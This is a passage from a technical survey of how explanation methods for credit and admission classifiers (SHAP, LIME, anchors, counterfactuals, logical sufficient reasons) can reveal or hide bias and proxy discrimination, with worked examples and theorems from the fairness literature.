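φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features have about 3.6 million orders and 1,024 sets, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so most programs estimate the result from a sample.

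Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula satisfies three conditions: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that LIME gives the same values if its weights follow a particular formula, and they described LIME's usual settings as heuristic.

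The proof takes v as given, however, and does not define what it means for a feature to be "unknown". A classifier needs a value for every feature. One option is to average the scores of real people who share the applicant's known features. Another is to fill in the unknown features with values from other applicants, as if all features were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two options agree only when the features are independent, and a proxy is by definition not independent of the protected feature.

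Suppose the data include ethnicity, but the classifier ignores it and gives applicants a score of 40 if their postcode is listed and 60 otherwise. Half the applicants belong to group B, and 30 percent of them live in listed districts. Nobody in group A does, so the average score is 57. For a group B applicant in a listed district, filling in values assigns −17 to postcode and 0 to ethnicity. Averaging over similar people assigns −15.5 to postcode and −1.5 to ethnicity, because learning that someone belongs to group B lowers their expected score from 57 to 54. The −1.5 therefore does not prove that the classifier uses ethnicity.

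The explanation also depends on the comparison group. If the analyst fills in values only from other applicants in listed districts, every substitute postcode is also a listed one, so postcode gets an attribution of exactly zero.

The way an analyst records a feature can also change the explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained the same classifier's income prediction for one person twice. Age was the most important feature when SHAP received it as a number, but the fifth most important when SHAP received it in 12 bands. Merging white and Asian people, or white and black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts often band ages and merge small categories for innocent reasons, so a lender could hide a classifier's reliance on a protected feature this way without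 looking suspicious.

Patel's results are less alarming than those of Hwang and colleagues, who found that when age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. Patel banded age in six ways and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. Depending on the banding, between 45 and 94 percent of them kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than rerunning the program would explain. But the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. Banding also changes the age that the classifier receives, so part of the change in SHAP values reflects a real change in the input. The two studies used different data and classifiers, so it is unclear how often ordinary banding would move a protected feature far enough down the ranking to be overlooked. Both suggest that the exact size of a SHAP value is unreliable.

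### Anchors: rules with few exceptions

An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the applicant, and the classifier nearly always makes the same decision about anyone else who fits it. The rule shows which few facts were enough to decide the applicant's case. The inventors of LIME proposed anchors because a LIME explanation does not show how different another applicant can be before it stops applying.

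*MAnchors* (2025) defines anchors formally. A rule's precision is the share of altered cases fitting it that get the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fit it. Among the rules that very probably have a precision of at least τ, the program picks the one with the widest coverage. An anchor therefore allows some exceptions, unlike a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest precise rule instead.

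The program cannot test every rule on every possible case, so it estimates precision by sampling. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) describes the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. The program soon stops sampling rules that do badly and uses most of its samples to compare the best rules, which are close in precision.

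The analyst chooses τ and how the program alters cases. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 24,000 and has a listed postcode. The classifier refuses 92 percent of sampled cases with an income below 25,000, 80 percent of those with a listed postcode, and 99 percent of those with both. At τ = 0.90, the anchor is "income below 25,000". At τ = 0.95, it is "income below 25,000 and a listed postcode". Only the second explanation includes the postcode, which is the proxy, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

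*Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), an astronomy paper that used anchors, warns that they can become long or cover very few cases near the boundary between two classes. Applicants who narrowly miss a loan are near this boundary, and they may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's features that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing anything about the classifier.

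To find the change, the program searches for an altered applicant x′ whose score is close to a target y′. It solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term pulls the score towards the target, and the second keeps x′ close to the real applicant x. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance d by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of applicants from the median) and adding the results. A rise of 5,000 in income then counts as small if incomes vary widely. Minimizing this sum also tends to change only one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

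Suppose an applicant would reach 50 points with 6,000 more income or with an unlisted postcode. If the median absolute deviation of income is 8,000, the income change has a distance of 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.75. The same formula would divide by zero for postcode, because the median absolute deviation of a yes-or-no feature is zero when fewer than half the applicants have it. The analyst therefore has to make up a distance for the postcode change. If the analyst picks 1, the income change is smaller and goes in the letter to the applicant. If the analyst picks 0.5, the postcode change goes in instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) disputes the idea that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale, and warns that such explanations leave decision-makers with unchecked power.

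Wachter and colleagues showed that the way distance is measured can affect how much an explanation changes a person's race. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data in which such models tend to be biased against black students. They then computed what would have to change for each student's prediction to be exactly average. Race was coded 0 for white and 1 for black, but the program could at first pick any number. For one white student, it changed race from 0 to 0.9 under a plain squared distance, to 0.4 after they rescaled the features, and not at all under the distance they recommend.

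They then restricted race to 0 or 1. Under the recommended distance, the explanations for both black students in the example included becoming white as well as getting a higher exam score. The explanations for the three white students involved only the exam score. All five explanations came from the same classifier, so a white student who read only her own would have had no sign that it used race.

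A counterfactual that changes race is therefore good evidence that the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision didn't depend on it. Wachter and colleagues favour giving counterfactuals to everyone, but they say that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

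### Recourse and what it costs

Counterfactuals are more useful as advice than as grounds for challenging a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate two things that a refused applicant may want. Recourse means knowing what she can change to get a different decision next time, while contestation means challenging the present decision as wrong. If the bank has recorded three late payments for someone who made one, a counterfactual about her income gives her a goal but does not reveal the mistake.

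Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. An applicant who suspects that her postcode affected the decision could resubmit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. This seems a much better test for discrimination than waiting for the program to produce a counterfactual that changes the postcode.

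Recourse can also be unfair. Suppose two refused applicants, one from group A and one from group B, have the same score and each needs 2,000 more in income. A training course raises pay by 2,000 in group A but only by 1,000 in group B, because employers pay group B less. The applicant from group B needs two courses to get the same loan, but any formula that measures the distance between feature values treats the two applicants as equal. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) criticises such formulas because they ignore how one feature affects another and so misstate the effort each applicant needs to make.

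Its example shows that a classifier can have fair predictions and unfair recourse. Two groups have the same average income but different spreads, and the lender approves everyone above the average. Suppose incomes in each group follow a bell curve with an average of 40,000, and the standard deviation is 5,000 in the first group and 15,000 in the second. The lender approves half of each group, so the selection rates are equal, but the refused applicants are about 4,000 short on average in the first group and 12,000 short in the second.

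Researchers have proposed several measures of this kind of unfairness, and they can disagree:

- Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, compare how far refused people in each group are from the classifier's decision boundary. They added a penalty for the difference to the training process and reduced it without making the classifier perform worse.
- One of the definitions in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) compares the share of each group that can get approval within a fixed budget. In the income example, a rise of 5,000 would be enough for 68 percent of the refused applicants in the first group and 26 percent in the second.
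- *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) averages the cost over everyone in a group, including people who were approved and have nothing to change. The bank with three rules refused 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 58 of 100 in group B. If recourse costs each of them 3,000, the refused applicants look equally treated, but the average over the whole group is 1,200 in A and 1,740 in B.

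The last measure seems the most sensible for a lender that refuses one group more often, since its recourse can count as fair under the other two. All three rely on the explanations being faithful to the classifier, although they can be less faithful for one group than for another. Barocas and colleagues note that recourse also depends on the classifier staying the same, so an applicant who raises her income as instructed may find that the bank has retrained it.

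### What an attribution to postcode can prove

Suppose the analyst has made every choice sensibly, and SHAP gives postcode −12.5. Has the bank discriminated?

The original three-rule bank shows why we can't settle this from the number. The 18 applicants it refused only because of their postcode all belonged to group B, which brought the ratio of selection rates down to 0.70. In a hypothetical second city with the same 200 incomes, payment records and postcodes, 9 of those 18 belong to each group, so the bank approves 51 people from each and the ratio is 1.

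Every LIME weight, SHAP value, anchor and counterfactual would be the same in both cities, because these methods use only the classifier and its inputs, which do not include ethnicity. The gap in outcomes exists only in the first city, and an applicant could not tell from any explanation of this classifier, however faithful, whether she lives there.

Even in the first city, the bank might be able to justify the postcode rule, for example if the loans are secured on houses and house prices are falling in the listed districts. Or the list might add little to the prediction and mostly track ethnicity. The attribution is −12.5 in both cases. Leonelli makes the general point that post-hoc methods identify the features that influenced a prediction but do not show whether the reasoning behind it was defensible by any explicit standard.

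An attribution to a proxy is still useful to an auditor, who can then compare that feature across the groups and ask the bank to justify its use.

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this difficulty the disagreement problem. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84 percent had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the paper's tests covered six attribution methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

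In a recent study of credit data, SHAP and LIME agreed more about which features matter than about their order. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained an opaque classifier on about 26,000 loan applications. The two methods had eight of their top ten features in common, but they put only about 71 percent of the pairs of shared features in the same order, which could have happened by chance (p = 0.18). These rankings average over many applicants, so they do not show how often the two methods conflict about one person.

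Turning the numbers into words can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng gave the leading features to a small language model and asked it to write the reasons for a decision. In a case they checked, the language model said that three of the four features had raised the applicant's risk when they had lowered it.

*XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP identified similar main features in German credit data, including the length and size of the loan. It treats such agreement as a sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique. That is reasonable, but the two versions of SHAP should agree because they estimate the same Shapley values. Agreement on the strongest features also may not help much with discrimination, because a proxy can have a modest weight and still produce a large gap between groups.

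Counterfactual programs can disagree even more. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) warn in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that different programs can explain the same case differently. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from Australian credit data, in which ten programs explained one loan decision so differently that a lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching programs.

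Some of this disagreement is harmless. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, while a counterfactual method finds the nearest case that would be approved, and both explanations can be correct for the same refusal. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, since each depends on its own assumptions and no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state those assumptions.

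A refused applicant is at a disadvantage because the bank chooses the method used to explain its decision. The bank can compute several explanations, each accurate by its own method's standard, and send her the one that does not mention her postcode. A regulator could make this harder by requiring lenders to commit to a method and its settings before they see any applications.

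## What a logical reason for a decision proves about bias

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision, regardless of the person's other features. It leaves the analyst fewer choices than LIME or SHAP does. LIME and Anchors can at best approximate a sufficient reason.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) showed in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that the exact reasons for one unobjectionable decision sometimes prove that the same classifier would base another decision on a protected feature.

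### The college admission example

Darwiche and Hirth's theory covers classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no facts. Such a classifier amounts to a logical formula, which is true of the people it accepts and false of the people it refuses. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of four further conditions:

- they have applied before;
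- they have good grades;
- they have work experience;
- they come from a rich hometown.

In this example, a college applicant's hometown is the protected feature. Susan passed the exam and is applying for the first time. She has good grades, no work experience and a rich hometown, so the college admits her.

The applicant's admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that she passed the exam and has good grades, and the other is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Either pair guarantees admission, but no single fact does. All three facts together also guarantee admission, but they are not a sufficient reason because they include more than is needed.

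The complete reason for a decision joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Susan's complete reason is that she passed the exam and either has good grades or comes from a rich hometown.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Susan's admission is unbiased because her grades would still get her in if she came from a poorer town. If she did not have good grades, the only sufficient reason for admitting her would be the exam and her hometown together. The college would then refuse an otherwise identical applicant from a poorer town, so her admission would be biased in her favour.

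### Two theorems about bias

The first theorem is that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

To prove it, suppose that some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. Changing the applicant's protected features does not change any fact in that reason. Those facts guarantee the decision, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased.

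If a decision is unbiased, no change to the protected features alters it, so the applicant's unprotected facts guarantee it on their own. Removing those facts one at a time, except any the guarantee still needs, leaves a sufficient reason that contains no protected feature. A decision that has no such reason must therefore be biased.

The sufficient reasons don't all have to contain the same protected feature. Another college in the paper admits anyone with good grades who also passed the exam, is male, or comes from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are both protected. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. The college would still admit him if he were a woman or if his hometown were poorer, but not if both changed at once, so testing one feature at a time would miss the bias.

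The second theorem is that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Half of this follows from the first theorem, because a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

The other half relies on sufficient reasons being minimal, as Susan's second reason shows. Passing the exam and coming from a rich hometown guarantees admission, but passing the exam alone does not. So the college must refuse some possible applicant who passed the exam, and that applicant cannot come from a rich hometown. The college would admit an otherwise identical applicant who did. These two applicants differ only in a protected feature but get different decisions, so the classifier is biased. The same argument works for any sufficient reason that contains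 a protected feature.

The first theorem has limited practical use when there is only one protected feature, because anyone who can run the classifier twice can change that feature and see whether the decision changes. The second is more useful because it lets an auditor draw conclusions about people whose files the auditor has never seen.

Five yes-or-no features make 32 possible applicants to Susan's college. Only two get biased decisions. Both are first-time applicants who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience, and they differ only in whether their hometown is rich. But ten of the 32 have a sufficient reason that mentions the hometown, and any one of these ten would show that the classifier is biased, while the other 22 would not. For example, if an applicant with good grades failed the exam, the failed exam is the only sufficient reason for refusing them. An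 auditor who sees no protected feature in one person's reasons therefore can't tell whether the classifier as a whole is biased.

An explanation that isn't minimal can also suggest bias where there is none. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, point out that the path an applicant follows through a decision tree guarantees the decision but may contain any number of redundant facts. If a tree tests sex first and then applies the same rules to men and women, sex appears on every path even though it isn't part of any sufficient reason.

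### When some combinations of features cannot occur

The proof of the second theorem changes an applicant's hometown and keeps everything else the same. This assumes that every combination of features is possible, but some combinations are not. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring such constraints can make fair decisions look unfair and vice versa.

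In one example, a classifier awards staff bonuses using separate yes-or-no features for "male" and "female". It gives a bonus to men who met their goals and to women who met theirs, and every employee is one or the other. An automatic test that switches off "male" without switching on "female" creates an employee who is neither. The classifier gives this employee no bonus, so the test reports bias, even though every actual employee who met their goals gets a bonus.

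In the second example, the test misses real unfairness. An employer gives bonuses only to men, and the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. A woman takes the leave and gets no bonus. Changing only her sex would produce a man who took three months of leave. No such man can exist, so the test has nobody to compare her with, even though the employer denied her the bonus because she is a woman.

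Cooper and Bousdira deal with both problems by looking at reasons instead of pairs of people. Among employees who can exist, being a woman and having taken the leave would each guarantee the woman's refusal. Cooper and Bousdira discard a reason if another reason for the same decision covers all the same people and more. They therefore discard having taken the leave, because being a woman covers everyone who took it as well as the women who didn't. They call a reason fair if it contains no protected feature, and a decision unfair if none of its remaining reasons is fair. This refusal is unfair under that definition because the only remaining reason is being a woman.

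Their adoption example shows that a rule's wording can mislead. An agency records whether the first parent shares the child's race, whether the second parent does, and whether the parents share a race with each other. Only the last feature is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves a couple if both parents share the child's race, or if neither does but they share a race with each other.

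Across all possible families, the rule approves every couple of the same race and refuses every mixed-race couple. When both parents and the child are of the same race, the approval seems to rest on two unprotected facts, that each parent matches the child. But any two of the three matches imply the third, so these two facts together mean that the parents match each other. The only reason left for the approval is that the parents share a race, which is unfair.

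Cooper and Bousdira prove that if no constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one, a decision that has a fair reason when the constraints are ignored still has one when they are taken into account. In that case, an auditor who ignores the constraints may raise false alarms, as with the bonuses, but will not clear an unfair decision. This result doesn't cover the leave and adoption examples, because both involve links between protected and unprotected features.

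### Three definitions of a fair classifier

Cooper and Bousdira compare three ways to define fairness for a whole classifier, from the weakest to the strictest:

- Changing protected features never changes a decision, provided that both versions of the person can exist.
- Every decision has at least one fair reason.
- All the reasons for every decision are fair.

A classifier that meets one of these definitions also meets those above it. The three are equivalent when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. Otherwise, a classifier can meet one definition but fail a stricter one.

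A company's rule on working from home meets only the first definition. The company allows working from home for anyone who recently took parental leave, except part-timers who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't mention sex, but the company requires women who give birth to take both kinds of leave and doesn't let part-time men take both. So the rule refuses all part-time women and accepts part-time men who took either kind. The broadest reason for refusing a part-time woman who took both is that she is a woman and works part-time, so there is no fair reason for refusing her.

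A second adoption rule, which approves a couple only if both parents share the child's race, meets the first two definitions but not the third. Every refusal has a fair reason, which is that one parent's race does not match the child's. But being a mixed-race couple also guarantees refusal, and neither reason is broader than the other. A rule that requires only one parent to match the child meets all three definitions.

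Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice between the second and third definitions to people who know the field. The third seems right for the adoption agency, because a rule exists that meets it. In other cases, the constraints are so tight that only a classifier that treats everyone the same could meet the third definition.

The stricter definitions may also be much harder to test. Testing the first is coNP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every classifier. An auditor can still try a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values that make a formula true. One run is enough if the classifier and the constraints can be written as formulas.

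Cooper and Bousdira give only upper limits on how hard the other two definitions are to test. Testing the second means checking that for every person there is a fair reason such that, for every rival reason, there is a case showing that the rival does not displace it. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" can add a level of difficulty. The second definition is therefore at most on the fourth level of a standard hierarchy of problem classes, and the third definition is at most on the third level, while the first is on the lowest. Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that this complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply.

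### Reasons that apply to only one sex

Suppose the employer in the leave example drops its men-only rule and instead refuses a bonus to anyone who took three months of parental leave. Only women can be refused the bonus, yet the new rule is fair by all three definitions because the broadest reason for each refusal is the leave, which is not a protected feature.

As a remedy, Cooper and Bousdira suggest protecting more features, such as maternity leave, but warn against protecting everything connected to sex. For example, people on maternity leave must be employed, but that doesn't make employment a protected feature. They also describe a stricter option that uses a diagram of causes and protects everything that sex influences. Experts would then have to decide which of those influences are acceptable.

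In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) instead ask whom a reason applies to. They call a reason a factor of proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected feature but can apply only to people with the same value of that feature. "Took three months of leave" fits this definition because it applies only to women.

The main example uses German credit data, reduced to ten yes-or-no features, and a small neural network that rates applicants as good or bad risks. The network rates Yahya, a man, as a good risk. The explanation for his rating lists his age, his savings, the duration of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his single status, but not his sex. However, no single woman in the data wants a car loan, so in that dataset the explanation can apply only to men.

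Sonna and Grastien also prove that, under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, one classifier can be biased and another unbiased even though both treat every real person identically. For example, any classifier that ignores sex becomes biased if its decision is reversed for one imaginary applicant, such as a single woman who wants a car loan, because it would then treat an otherwise identical man differently. If no such woman exists, the original and altered classifiers still make the same decision for every real applicant.

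The proof is sound, but its application to Yahya is less convincing. Sonna and Grastien define a decision as biased only if all of the person's explanations are biased, and they show only one of Yahya's. The absence of single women seeking car loans is also only a pattern in one dataset, and such a woman could apply later. Hawa, the woman in the paper's own example of computing an explanation, is single and wants a car loan.

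Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya's decision is biased but fair. They consider a decision fair if people with the same underlying aptitude get the same result, even if that aptitude shows up differently in the records of men and women. They match Yahya with a woman who is not single but has the same age, savings and loan duration, and the network rates her a good risk too. But the theory assumes that someone already knows which men correspond to which women, and pairing Yahya with a different woman might lead to the opposite conclusion.

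### How programs compute the reasons

The simplest program finds one sufficient reason at a time. For Hawa, it started with all ten of her features and tried dropping each in turn. If anyone who shared her remaining features could get a different decision, it put the feature back. It dropped her sex, job, housing, savings, loan amount and marital status, which left her age, account balance, loan duration and purpose as the reason. Trying the features in another order can produce a different reason.

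The first theorem concerns all the sufficient reasons for a decision, so knowing one is not enough to apply it. There can be too many to list. Audemard and colleagues found 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a decision tree's classification of a single image of a handwritten digit.

Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by computing the complete reason directly:

1. Rewrite the classifier as a circuit that asks one question at each branch.
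2. At each branch, add an option for people who would get the same decision whichever answer they gave.
3. Delete every option that requires a fact that isn't true of the applicant.

What remains is the complete reason. The last two steps take time proportional to the circuit's size, no matter how many sufficient reasons there are.

To test a decision for bias, the program replaces every unprotected fact in the complete reason with "true". Susan's complete reason, "exam and (grades or hometown)", becomes "true", so her admission is unbiased. If she didn't have good grades, her complete reason would be "exam and hometown", which becomes "hometown". The decision would then be biased because it would depend on her hometown. Susan's original complete reason also depends on her hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased even though her admission is not.

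*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) identifies the first step, converting the classifier into a circuit, as the bottleneck for larger applications. Programs can convert random forests, some probabilistic classifiers and certain kinds of neural network, but the circuit may become too large. Researchers did convert a network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in images of 256 pixels, and found that one sufficient reason for calling an image a 0 consisted of three white pixels. The network would classify any image with those three white pixels as a 0, even if it looked nothing like a digit, so an exact reason may still make little sense to a person.

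The complete reason for a decision is much easier to compute for decision trees. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives a formula for computing it directly from a tree, even one with numerical features. If a tree tests only whether income is below 20,000, it treats 25,000 and 90,000 the same, so the program can treat income as a yes-or-no fact.

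Counterfactuals are also a quicker way to check a decision tree for bias. Darwiche and Ji give the example of Luna, who applies to a college with a different rule from Susan's. Her hometown is rich, this is not her first application, and she has work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam. All four sufficient reasons for her admission include her hometown. A single counterfactual gives the same information, because the college would refuse her if she came from a poorer hometown and nothing else changed. In a tree, the number of minimal sets of changes that would alter the decision is at most the number of end points with a different outcome. A program can therefore list them all and look for one that involves only protected features.

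*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the difficulty of such tasks for three kinds of classifier. In the table, "fast" means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and "harder" is the next level of difficulty.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
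|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that reverse a decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Check whether given facts guarantee a decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | Hard | Fast | Harder |

The last row matters less for detecting bias than for writing a short letter to an applicant, since both theorems need reasons without unnecessary features, but not the shortest such reasons. Audemard and colleagues also proved that, for trees, a program can quickly find which features occur in every sufficient reason for a decision and which occur in at least one. If there is only one protected feature, the decision is biased if that feature occurs in every sufficient reason, and the classifier is biased if it occurs in at least one.

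Classifiers that combine many trees are harder to explain. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), most explanation tasks stay manageable if there are few trees, but the boosted trees that lenders might use contain hundreds. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found that even some models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation that the checks require for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike and looks for reasons in the resulting smaller network. The facts it finds also guarantee the original network's decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs far fewer checks for networks that give each feature its own small component, but reports that the checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

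*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by accepting explanations that may not be minimal and estimating how far from minimal they are. The facts in these explanations still guarantee the decision, but some may be unnecessary. If such an explanation mentions sex, the second theorem doesn't apply until someone has shown that sex is needed.

Exact reasons are easiest to compute for small trees and rule lists. People can already read these models, but exact reasons are still useful because a reader can easily miss a redundant question or an impossible combination. *ReasonX* (2026) tested a decision tree by looking for changes to age, sex or race, alone or in pairs, that would reverse its decisions, and found that the tree depended substantially on these features. The paper relates this test to direct discrimination under EU law and says that it does not cover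 proxies or indirect discrimination.

### Unequal outcomes without a logical link

The hypothetical bank with three rules refused 18 people, all from group B, only because of their postcodes. Each refusal has one sufficient reason, the listed postcode. If an auditor treats only ethnicity as protected, none of the 18 decisions is biased, and neither is the classifier. If the auditor also protects postcode, as Darwiche and Hirth's definition allows, all 18 are biased. They would also be biased in the hypothetical second city, where the selection rates are equal. The theorems take the list of protected features as given, and the verdict here depends on which features the auditor includes.

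Sonna and Grastien's definition can detect the postcode rule without treating postcode as a protected feature, but only if the link to ethnicity has no exceptions. Suppose nobody in group A lives in a listed district. The reason "listed postcode" then applies only to group B, so it counts as proxy discrimination. Now suppose one of the 60 group A applicants who pass the other rules moves into a listed district. The bank approves 59 people from group A and 42 from group B, so the ratio of selection rates barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.71. But the reason now applies to someone in each group, so it no longer counts as proxy discrimination.

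Most real proxies have exceptions like this. Cooper and Bousdira describe strict constraints as a special case of statistical correlations and leave the general case to future research. Their definitions also assume that someone already knows the constraints.

Institutions that screen for proxies already consider how strongly features correlate with a protected one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that their reviews look for high correlations and that they often keep green, yellow and red lists of features. A postcode could be on the red list even if a few members of group A live there. But the paper also says it is unclear how to set thresholds that work across demographic groups, so two reviewers could put the same postcode on different lists.

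## What theory says explanations cannot show

Exact reasons can prove that a classifier is biased if someone can write the classifier as a formula and decide which features to protect. Other theorems set limits on what simple rules can achieve and what people can learn from explanations. These theorems rest on assumptions that may not hold for a real bank.

### What a simple rule gives up

A common way to make a classifier readable is to leave out some of the features, so that it treats people who differ only in those features alike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that this harms both a disadvantaged group and the decision-maker.

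In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, each applicant has a true value to the decision-maker, such as their chance of repaying a loan. This value depends on the applicant's features and not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that it makes up a smaller share of the people with higher-value combinations of features. A simple rule pools applicants who match on some features, ignores their other features, and assigns everyone in a pool its average value. Short decision trees work this way. The decision-maker accepts people from the best pool downwards until no places are left. They measure efficiency, which is the average value of the people accepted, and equity, which is the disadvantaged group's share of those people.

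Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and group B is disadvantaged:

| Income | Payment record | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| High | Late payments | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | Clean | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Late payments | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |

The bank has money for 24 loans and looks only at income. It picks 24 applicants at random from the 80 with high incomes, whose average chance of repaying is 0.75. On average, borrowers repay 18 of the loans, and 6 of the 24 go to applicants in group B.

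The bank could instead lend first to the ten people in group B with high incomes and clean records, then pick the other 14 at random from the remaining 70 high-income applicants. Borrowers would repay 19.2 loans on average, and group B would get 12. If the bank could make 80 loans or more, both rules would give the same result, so the more complex rule is never worse.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule in their model allows an improvement like this. The theorem does not guarantee a large improvement, and the proof sometimes works by moving only a tiny fraction of the people in one pool.

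The better rule in the example also treats people in group B more favourably than people in group A with identical records. If the groups are ethnic groups, this is direct discrimination. Suppose the bank takes payment records into account but still ignores group membership. It then picks all 24 borrowers from the 50 people with high incomes and clean records. On average, these borrowers repay 21.6 loans, but group B gets 4.8 loans, fewer than under the income rule. So a bank that may not use group membership can't assume that a more complex rule will help group B. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that decision-makers may lawfully take some kinds of disadvantage into account, such as where someone grew up.

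### How simplifying creates a reason to discriminate

In this example, people with the same income and payment record are equally likely to repay, so a bank that knows both has no use for group membership. If the bank ignores payment records, group membership helps predict repayment. Among high-income applicants, the average chance of repaying is 0.77 in group A and 0.70 in group B, where a smaller share have clean records. A bank that cares only about repayment should then give all 24 loans to group A. Compared with ignoring group membership, this would raise the expected number of repaid loans from 18 to 18.4 and reduce group B's loans from 6 to none.

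Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when a rule ignores group membership and groups together people of different value, adding group membership to the rule makes it more efficient but less equitable.

They connect this theorem with laws that stop US employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where such laws took effect. A likely explanation is that some employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race. That fits the theorem, although the experiment tested human employers, not classifiers.

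The theorem is about a bank's motive, and a law against direct discrimination may stop the bank from acting on it. Group membership is also much harder to hide in a short list of rules than in an opaque classifier.

### When these theorems do not apply

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the disadvantaged group's share to fall with every step up in value, so their proof fails if even one good combination of features is unusually common in group B. Agarwal keeps the idea of pooling but proves a similar result without this condition, for simple rules that ignore group membership.

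Agarwal also replaces the measure of equity, which a bank could raise by lending to people in group B who are bound to default. The new measure counts errors, giving the most weight to refusing good applicants from the disadvantaged group and accepting bad ones from the advantaged group, and less weight to the opposite errors. If all the weights are equal, this measure of fairness is the same as accuracy, and the theorem adds little.

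Both versions assume that group membership carries no extra information once the features are known. This is false for the college applicants whose test scores mean different things depending on whether they could afford to retake the exam, so a college would have a reason to use group membership even without simplifying anything. Both versions also assume that each group includes people with every combination of features, which is false if only women can take a certain kind of leave.

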